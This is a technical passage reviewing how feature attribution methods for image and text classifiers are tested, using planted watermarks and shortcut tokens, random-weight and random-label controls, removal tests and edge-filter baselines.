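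The ceiling also gives a lower bound on how often the watermark matters. Take any image and compare the network's predictions with and without the watermark. If the two predictions are the same, they match the new label with probability at most $r$. If they differ, the network may be right every time. When $d$ is the share of images on which they differ, the network's true accuracy $p$ is at most $d + (1-d)r$, and therefore

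$$d \ge \frac{p-r}{1-r}$$

With an accuracy of 95% and $r=0.8$, adding or removing the watermark must change the prediction on at least 75% of images.

However, the network may also use the tumours, which still predict the new label quite well when $r$ is 0.8. A map with some of its scores on a tumour could therefore be correct. The tester can rule this out by setting $r$ to 0.5, so that nothing in the original image carries information about the new label.

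### The region a correct map should highlight

Networks can use the absence of a mark as well as its presence. Suppose the tester puts a watermark on the top edge of images labelled "cancer" and on the bottom edge of images labelled "healthy". A network can classify an image as healthy because there is a watermark at the bottom or because there is none at the top. If it relies on the missing watermark, a faithful map highlights an empty strip along the top edge.

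The region to check is therefore the union of all the places that any of the manipulations could have changed:

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels that manipulation $l$ would change in image $x$. If only the cancer images get a watermark, the region for a healthy image is the place where the watermark would have been. A tester who counted only visible watermarks would reject every correct map of a healthy image.

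A correct map does not have to cover the whole union. The network with two possible watermarks could use only the top edge and still be right every time, so the test should penalise scores outside the union but not gaps inside it.

### Attribution methods on altered bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each to separate two easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern. They set $r$ to 0.5 and altered only the images with the positive label. Each network's data had one of five manipulations: blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels or a small watermark. Each pair of species had 200 test images, and 70% of the networks classified more than 95% correctly.

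For these networks, the researchers calculated the share of attribution inside the union region $R$,

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. They expected a share near 100%, because only the region helps to predict the label. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect.

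This measure is stricter than visual inspection. If the region covers 10% of an image and its pixels score five times as high as the others, it will stand out on the map. Yet its share of the attribution is only $0.5/(0.5+0.9)$, or 36%, because the low scores elsewhere add up over a large area.

Some attribution outside the region may also be correct. A network might detect that the centre of a photograph is unusually dark by comparing it with the edges, which would make the edges suppressors. This objection applies less to the watermark results, because a network can recognise black and white letters without using the rest of the picture.

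The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that a network had relied on its absence. LIME has this problem because its altered copies of an image can cover a watermark but never add one. Its explanations could easily mislead a user about why a network that relies on a missing watermark gave a negative answer.

Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks through training. As a network's accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, it must rely on the manipulation for more and more images, so the share of attribution in the manipulated region should rise too. This rise was clearest for SHAP on watermarks. For other methods and manipulations, it was slight or erratic. The lack of a clear trend concerns me more than a low share, because a steady amount of stray attribution would lower the share throughout training but still let it rise.

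In another 100 runs, they changed how visible the manipulation was while keeping its region the same. For watermarks, they varied the font size from 7 to 15 pixels. The only consistent trend was that SHAP put less attribution on smaller watermarks, which are the ones a developer would most need help finding.

In a further 120 networks, they varied $r$ between 0.5 and 1. To decide what to expect, they applied the Shapley formula to accuracy, with the altered region and the rest of the image as the two players. For a network of accuracy $p$, the region alone gives $p$, both together give $p$, neither gives 0.5, and the rest alone gives at most $r$. The region's share of the total is then at least

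$$\frac{2p-r-0.5}{2p-1}$$

For a perfect network and $r=0.8$, this is 70%. SHAP's share for watermarks clearly fell as $r$ rose, as the formula allows, but its shares for the other manipulations showed no such pattern. These results are weaker evidence than those at $r=0.5$, because SHAP divides the output for one image, while the formula divides accuracy over a whole data set.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before any real analysis by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. They also applied this approach to text, giving beer reviews random labels and then changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks they trained on these reviews were over 97% accurate. These networks used attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of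 the text and which people often read as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, and the pattern varied when the researchers retrained the networks.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

An earlier experiment shows why reassigning the labels matters. In their 2020 study, which also tested mislabelled images, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate when shown only the backgrounds. They took this as proof that it had learned the spurious feature, and compared its maps with a reference map that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal.

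The structural similarity to this reference was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods, and below 0.08 for the other two. A second reference weighted the background by the scores the method gave the same background without an animal. Similarity to the second reference ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could identify the spurious background.

The second comparison is partly circular, because a method that always highlighted bamboo stems, whatever the network had learned, would match its own earlier output very well. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, was one of the two worst methods against the first reference, with a score of 0.075, and the best against the second, with 0.98.

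Zhou and colleagues also object to the first reference. They found that a network trained on this data could be highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was sufficient, but not that the network ignored the animal. A map that gave half of its scores to a dog might therefore have been correct. Cutting out the dog does not fully solve the problem, because the dog-shaped hole in the bamboo still reveals that a dog was there.

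The experiment can still detect a method that gives the background no importance. To count importance assigned to the animal as an error, the researchers would have had to give each photograph a random label and choose the background to match. Half of the dogs would then have appeared against the sky, and the animal would have been useless for predicting the label.

### Comparing two networks on the same picture

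*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares attributions between two networks, which doesn't require a complete correct map for either. Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, in every combination, to make 100,000 pictures. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. If a picture shows a dog in a bedroom, the dog should matter more to the object network than to the scene network, so its attribution should be higher for the object network.

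They checked this by removing the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. TCAV, a concept-based method, showed the largest difference between the two networks, followed by Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation, tended to give similar maps for both.

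In another test, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch to a scene and adjusted the patch's pixels until the network's output was almost the same as without it. In over 80% of the pictures, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored the patch much higher than the scenery it replaced. A viewer would probably conclude that the dog had affected the prediction. Equal outputs do not strictly require equal maps, though, because a function can have the same value but different slopes at two points.

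A network may not rely entirely on a feature even when that feature correlates perfectly with a class. In one check, Yang and Kim trained a scene network on data in which a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. Removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, so it could still recognise most of them by the scenery. Their comparison allows for this because it requires only that the dog get more attribution in this network than in one trained with dogs in every scene, where removing the dog made little difference.

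### Shapes hidden in noise

Researchers can also generate the whole image. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. Both places count as correct in every image, since a missing T is as informative as an L.

A harder task puts both shapes in every picture and makes each one lighter or darker than the background. In one class the shapes are both lighter or both darker, and in the other there is one of each. Neither shape predicts the class by itself, so a classifier that beats chance must use both. This guarantee is stronger than in the simplest task, which a classifier can solve by looking at one corner. In a third task, the shapes move and rotate.

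Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of classifier and found that none was best overall. Most methods did worse when neighbouring pixels of the background noise were correlated, which lets pixels outside the shapes act as suppressors. The results also depended on the classifier. Two networks with similar accuracy could have very different attribution maps, so a method that works well on one type of network needs to be tested again on another.

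A classifier might use only some of a shape's pixels, and Clark and colleagues accept that a map showing only those pixels would be as correct as one showing the whole shape. One of their measures is therefore the share of attribution that falls inside the shapes, which does not penalise a map for leaving out parts of them. They also warn that the moving shapes had to be very prominent for the classifiers to learn them, which makes that task less like finding an ordinary object in a photograph.

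### Words planted in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words, or tokens, in film reviews and online comments to create three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token indicates the label. In another, a token indicates the label only if a second token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determines the label. They added these examples to the ordinary training data, making it 20% larger.

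A network trained on the mixed data had to be nearly 100% accurate on new texts with the shortcut, and one trained only on the original data, which did not contain the shortcut, had to be at chance on the same texts. Both conditions held. The networks trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so the other words in those texts did not help to predict the labels.

The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, for short sentences from film reviews. An LSTM processes a text word by word, while BERT is a larger network that had already been trained on a lot of text.

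| Method | Network | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, by length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

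No method is best for both networks, and small choices within a method also matter. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, which the software must reduce to one score. Using the gradient's length worked very well for BERT, but averaging its components found fewer than half of the planted tokens, probably because positive and negative components cancel.

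On longer film reviews, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but it found only 35% of the tokens when the shortcut used two tokens and depended on context. Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The two checks also do not show whether the network uses the context token. Every test text for the context shortcut contains that token, so a network that used only the other token would still score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding lone tokens to ordinary training examples, but the accuracy check does not confirm that it worked. If a network did ignore the context token, a faithful method would find only one of the two tokens and score 0.5. Deleting the context token and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the network uses it.

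### Removing features when the data cannot be rebuilt

A tester who has only a trained network and its original data can use a removal test. The Deletion test masks the features that the explanation map ranks highest, and a large fall in the class score is evidence for the map. The opposite version keeps only those features, and a high score is evidence for the map. Neither version requires a known correct explanation, but both can give the wrong result.

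Removing a feature may not reveal that a network uses it if another feature is redundant with it. Suppose a network answers "pneumonia" if an X-ray has a hospital tag in either the left or the right corner, and this X-ray has both. Removing either tag alone doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that whichever tag the tester removes first will therefore appear useless. Defining reliance by the effect of changing one feature alone also misses such a pair, so a tester who suspects redundancy has to remove both together.

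Masked images are also unlike the images the network learned from. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classified as containing a tumour. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Predictions for many masked scans shifted in the same direction, an effect called missingness bias. In a removal test, this bias would give a map a good score for highlighting almost anything. It also directly affects LIME and SHAP, because they calculate their scores from altered copies of the image.

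To measure the bias, the researchers compare how often the network predicts each class before and after random masking. If $p_c$ is the share of clean images that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

It is zero if the shares stay the same. If "healthy" rises from 50% to 90% of the predictions, it is about 0.37.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. They replace its logits $z$ for a masked input with $Wz+b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction for the clean input as often as possible. For two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the whole network did. On the brain scans, it also improved LIME and SHAP in a test of whether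 the top-ranked features were enough to preserve the prediction.

This correction takes little compute and is worth trying, but a bias near zero does not mean the masked predictions are right. A program that guessed "tumour" and "healthy" in the original proportions would have no bias by this measure. Some of the shift may also be legitimate, because a scan whose tumour lies under the mask should look healthy. Since the correction uses only the logits, it can't restore information that the network lost earlier.

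Remove-and-retrain tests, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced, deal with unnatural inputs by including them in training. The tester masks the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained with masks, a fall should mean that the missing pixels carried information.

But the new network may use different features from the old one. If the old network used only the left tag, a correct map highlights only that tag. After the tester masks that tag, the new network can learn to use the one on the right and be just as accurate, so the correct map fails the test, while a map that wrongly highlighted both tags would pass.

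The masks can also reveal the label. If a method outlines the animal, the new network may recognise a dog by the shape of the hole and remain accurate even though every pixel of the dog is gone. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) avoid this in *Don't be fooled* by evaluating every method with a single additional network trained on randomly masked inputs. Because its training masks are random, it can't learn to associate their shapes with classes. However, it is still a different network from the one the maps are supposed to explain.

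Labels can leak even without informative masks, because many attribution methods explain one chosen class and a tester may choose the true one. Suppose there are two equally common diagnoses, and two symptoms that each independently point to the correct one in 70% of patients. A doctor who sees both symptoms can be right 70% of the time, since they have to guess whenever the symptoms disagree. If a method that knows the true diagnosis shows the doctor only the symptom that best supports it, that symptom is misleading only when both are, which happens in 9% of patients. The doctor is then right 91% of the time, despite seeing one symptom instead of two.

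Jethani and colleagues found signs of this leak in heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. When they gave the explanation methods the true label, many of the selected feature subsets predicted it better than the complete input did. Errors in the evaluating network may explain some of this advantage, but it was smaller for methods that consider the probabilities of all classes together. A tester can prevent the leak by explaining the predicted class instead of the true one, although the selected features may still make that prediction look more certain than it was.

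### From artificial marks to natural features

Yang and Kim acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" that a method that does well on their pictures will be right about real ones. They argue that artificial tests are easier, so a method that fails them will probably fail harder tests too. This seems right for most failures, but an artificial mark can be hard to identify for reasons that don't apply to other features. LIME may miss a thin stripe of noise because its superpixels don't follow the stripe, and still correctly identify a patch of snow. Clark and colleagues likewise accept that a benchmark like theirs could lead someone to reject a method that is good enough for its purpose.

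The successes are more doubtful because a watermark is small, has sharp edges and predicts the label by itself, whereas the signs of a disease may be faint, spread over both lungs and meaningful only in combination. Results often fail to carry over even from one artificial feature to another. SHAP tracked watermarks much better than changes in colour or blur, and gradient times input performed perfectly when the LSTM's shortcut was a single word but poorly when it required a second.

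A tester can bring the test closer to the real application by planting features that resemble the suspected one. If the suspected feature is a faint difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-ray machines, a faint change in contrast is a better test than a letter stamped on the images. It also helps to vary the strength of the planted feature, include a case in which two features matter only in combination, and use the same type of network as in the real application.

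Zhou and colleagues suggest using image generators to plant more realistic features. RoentMod, the tool that adds diseases to real chest X-rays, could do this. A tester could assign random labels to healthy X-rays and add edema to the positive ones. But the tool usually also enlarges the heart when it adds edema, so a network could pass the accuracy check by using heart size instead of the fluid. The tester would therefore have to let a correct map highlight any part of the X-ray that the tool changed.

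## Comparing attribution maps with control models and simple image filters

Planting a feature requires new data and a new network. It takes less work for a tester who already has a network and its maps to remove what the network learned and check whether the maps change. Suppose a map highlights the muzzle in a photograph of a wolf. If a network that has learned nothing about wolves produces the same map for that photograph, the first map is no evidence that the trained network relies on the muzzle.

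Let $h_1$ be the probability that a map highlights a hospital tag when the network relies on the tag, and $h_0$ the probability that it does so when the network ignores the tag. Seeing the tag highlighted multiplies the odds of reliance by $h_1/h_0$:

$$\frac{P(\text{relies}\mid\text{highlighted})}{P(\text{ignores}\mid\text{highlighted})} = \frac{h_1}{h_0}\cdot\frac{P(\text{relies})}{P(\text{ignores})}$$

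Suppose a map highlights the tag with probability $h_1$ if the network relies on it and $h_0$ if it doesn't. If a tester starts with a 30% probability of reliance, and $h_1$ is 0.9 and $h_0$ is 0.1, seeing the tag highlighted raises that probability to 79%. If both are 0.9, it stays at 30%. Controls are one way to estimate $h_0$, which can't be estimated from maps of the trained network alone.

Passing a control is only weak evidence that an attribution map is valid, although failing one counts against it. A program that returned new random noise for every network would pass easily, because two random maps have almost no similarity.

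### Random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two controls in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that researchers still use. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step, the tester recomputes the map and compares it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing.

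The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the network's weights were randomized, but those from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not. For example, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays and for one with completely random weights. A doctor who saw only the trained network's map might well have assumed that the network had learned to judge age from the highlighted bones.

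This failure has a theoretical explanation. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that other researchers had proved that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

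A small calculation shows how both can happen. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline behaves roughly like the gradient multiplied by the input, so black pixels always score zero. Suppose half of an image's pixels are black, with value 0, and the other half are white, with value 1. Two unrelated random networks give the white pixels unrelated gradients. In both maps, however, the black pixels share the lowest absolute score and the white pixels all rank above them. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the black pixels all have an average rank of 0.25, and the white pixels are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The rank correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the difference between the two groups:

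$$\frac{0.0625}{0.0625 + 0.0104} \approx 0.86$$

If the signs are kept, a white pixel is as likely to rank near the bottom as near the top, so the expected correlation is zero. The two maps look alike because they come from the same picture, and only the signs show that the networks have nothing in common.

The choice of similarity measure can also decide whether a method passes. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing and Guided Backpropagation as failing, yet by SSIM the two methods' maps stayed about equally similar to their originals. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights check to a new type of network and finds more similarity by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation. Researchers have not agreed on how similar two maps must be to count as the same, so a tester should choose the measure and the cut-off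 before running the check.

Similar experiments have supported the finding about Guided Backpropagation. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, their 2020 study of mislabelled birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues also re-initialised part of a trained network. Methods that alter the backward pass, such as Guided Backpropagation, were insensitive to the weights in the higher layers, so their maps could not show that those layers no longer worked. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

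An attribution map from a partly random network is harder to interpret than one from a fully random network. If only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to fur and muzzles, so even a faithful map could keep highlighting the animal until more layers are randomized.

### Random labels

Randomising a network's weights removes everything it learned, including how to detect fur. The second control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* still trains the network, but removes the connection between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. They then compared its maps for new images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

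The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients kept the digit's shape, although many scores changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

If a network trained on random labels produces a similar map, the highlighted strokes are not evidence that the network trained on the correct labels learned which digit they form. The method may still be faithful, because the network trained on random labels may really respond to those strokes. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of brain or body scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are randomized, it did not explain the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

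### Another class's score

A simpler control uses only one network and compares its maps for "wolf" and "husky" on the same photograph. If the two maps are the same, the "wolf" map can't explain why the network preferred "wolf" to "husky".

With only two classes, even a perfectly faithful gradient map can fail this control. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for "husky" and "wolf" differ only in sign, and the two maps become identical if the software takes absolute values. A similar problem can occur with more classes, because the muzzle may be the best evidence both for "wolf" and against "husky". A photograph that contains both a dog and a bicycle makes a better test, since the two classes should then depend on different parts of the picture.

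In a related control, Kim and colleagues made changes to each image that were too small to notice but designed to alter the predicted class, then compared the maps before and after. A method that mostly redraws the image should give almost the same map twice. Their own method, RectGrad, blocks the backward pass through units that contribute little to the output, and its maps often changed a lot. But for some images, no method's map changed much. They suggest those images were close to the boundary between two classes, so the network's internal state had hardly changed. If so, a nearly unchanged map may be correct.

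### A filter that sees no model

An edge filter marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a classifier. The discrete Laplace filter, a common example, adds the brightness values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where brightness is uniform. If a pixel and three of its neighbours have a brightness of 0.8 and the fourth neighbour has 0.3, the result is $2.7-3.2=-0.5$.

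Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of simple image filters looked strikingly like some attribution maps. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized.

The structure of a convolutional network helps to explain the resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one layer, which slides a 3-by-3 grid of weights $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

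$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

so it depends on the image only through nine on-off values around the pixel. Across an even area these values are the same everywhere, and so is the gradient. At an edge they change, and the edge shows up on the map. This happens with random weights too.

The gradient correctly describes this small network, even though its map looks like an edge drawing, so resemblance to an edge filter doesn't prove that a method is bad. But it does mean that an animal's outline on a map is weak evidence that the network learned anything about the animal.

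A filter can also serve as a baseline in any test with a numerical score. If an attribution method puts 66% of its scores inside the box around the animal and an edge filter puts 64% there, the 66% is very little evidence for the method, however good its maps look.

### The objection that the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the random-weights test for reasons unrelated to the method. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a network with random weights may respond to it too. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the centre.

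They describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Their remedy is to compare maps over several tasks that the same image could belong to. If $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map for a network with random weights, the quantity to measure is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

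where $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld looked for tasks that separate the two networks. In one, they deleted half of the digit in some pictures and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to digit pictures, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small ImageNet photographs together, one from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and one from another five that included "baboon", and trained a network to name the class from the first group. It was about 77% accurate.

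Guided Backpropagation did well in all three experiments. For the combined photographs, its maps highlighted both objects when the network had random weights or only its original ImageNet training, but highlighted only the espresso after the network was trained on the new task. The plain gradient behaved the same way. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that as a necessary condition it may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

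The objection is correct that failing the control on ImageNet does not show that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network on every task. But for an ordinary digit classifier, the maps of the trained and random networks look alike, whatever the cause, so they are not evidence of what the classifier learned. The sensible response is to run the control on the images of interest and to include some pictures with more than one object.

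### The photographer's mark on the horses

The best-known success of attribution maps involves a mark on photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns in eight areas of the picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

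The neural network and the Fisher vector classifier were both good at finding horses. Their average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks true examples above the others, was 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that they found horses in very different ways. In one photograph, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About 20% of the horse pictures had similar tags at the bottom. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark.

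Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the classifiers on edited images as well as using the map. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction or its map. These edits are direct evidence of whether a classifier relies on the tag, and they would be convincing without any map, although for years nobody thought to try them until the maps drew attention to the corner.

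The researchers also automated the search with a procedure called SpRAy, which computes LRP maps for many pictures, shrinks the maps, and groups similar ones. It found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures. It also found that the neural network used the padding added around pictures to make them square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by eye. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

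Later work sometimes skipped the edits. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a different neural network on the same collection, found high relevance on the watermark in a horse picture, and took this as confirmation that the network relied on the watermark. The network may have done so, but this can't be assumed, because Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network ignored the watermark. The map supports the conclusion only if LRP would not have highlighted the watermark in a network that did not use it.

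### A mark that means nothing

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods would. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a pale, translucent logo with some text near the top, covering 1,983 of each picture's 16,384 pixels. They made three versions of the data:

- 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the mark, so it was a spurious feature.
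- Half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it said nothing about the class.
- No picture had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the average AUROC for telling dogs from cats, where 0.5 is chance.

| Marks in the training data | Tested with marks on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with marks on half of each | Tested without marks |
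|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network lost much of its performance when the mark was no longer associated with the class, so it had used the mark. It had also learned a good deal about the animals, since it still reached 0.86 on pictures without marks.

The researchers then gave every network the same test pictures, once with the mark and once without, and measured the relative importance of the marked area:

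$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{mean absolute score inside the marked area}}{\text{mean absolute score over the whole picture}}$$

A value of 1 means the area gets attribution in proportion to its size. The mark covers 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means it gets 24% of the attribution.

Clark and colleagues set out in advance the results they would expect under four explanations of the maps. If the maps reflect what the network learned about the classes, only the first network should give the area a high value. It should also do so in pictures without the mark, because a missing mark suggests a cat. If the maps highlight suppressors, the second network should also give the area a high value, since it may use the mark to clean up the pixels underneath. If they highlight anything unfamiliar, only the third network should give a high value. If they follow visual prominence,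 every network should give a high value whenever the mark is present.

The results were closest to the last prediction. These are the average values for cat pictures, with those for dogs being similar or somewhat lower:

| Method | Marked, trained on 80%/20% | Marked, trained on half of each | Marked, trained on none | Unmarked, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
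| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP, epsilon version | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

Deconvolution is closely related to Guided Backpropagation. The edge filter doesn't use the network, so its values are the same for all networks. These values fall within the range of those of the attribution methods. Placing the mark at random positions instead of a fixed one gave similar results.

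Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of the mark explained between 42% and 72%, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the mark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3%.

These percentages are easier to understand as a guessing game. If the values are roughly bell-shaped with equal spread, a share of explained variance $R^2$ between two groups of equal size means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group with probability

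$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{1-R^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 2 to 3%, this is 58 to 60%. Someone who saw one map from a network that had learned to use the mark and one from a network for which it was meaningless could therefore tell them apart only slightly better than by tossing a coin. For the presence of the mark, with the same two networks, the probability is 96 to 98%.

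The difference was small, but all five methods gave significantly higher values when the mark had been informative. An average of maps over many pictures can contain information that a single map does not, but interpreting it requires comparison with a control network.

### Inverted colours and changed lightness

The mark is brighter than its surroundings and has many sharp edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pixel values reversed, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. An edge filter gives the same absolute values for both versions.

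Now GradientSHAP and the epsilon version of LRP gave the marked area less importance when the mark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two networks trained on marked images. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of LRP still gave the area more importance when the mark was present. The first three methods therefore seem to respond mainly to the size of the input values, and the other two more to edges.

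In another experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In one version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the third version, all photographs had the same distribution of lightness.

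The networks trained on the first version relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Yet most of the methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures than in darker ones, whichever version the network was trained on. The difference was somewhat larger for the networks that relied on lightness.

Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures when lightness predicted the class, and showed no such difference when it didn't. Clark and colleagues call this the desired behaviour. The result is surprising because Deconvolution, like Guided Backpropagation, partly reconstructs the image, but one control can't rank methods for every purpose.

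The reliance on lightness was much stronger than the first network's reliance on the watermark, but it still made only a modest difference to most of the maps. This answers a possible objection to the watermark results, that the first network did so well without marks that its reliance on them was too weak to show up on the maps.

### Other explanations for the results

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test image determine the maps, largely regardless of the model. Their results are strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not show that a network learned to use it as a sign of the class. It is less clear whether the methods misdescribed these networks.

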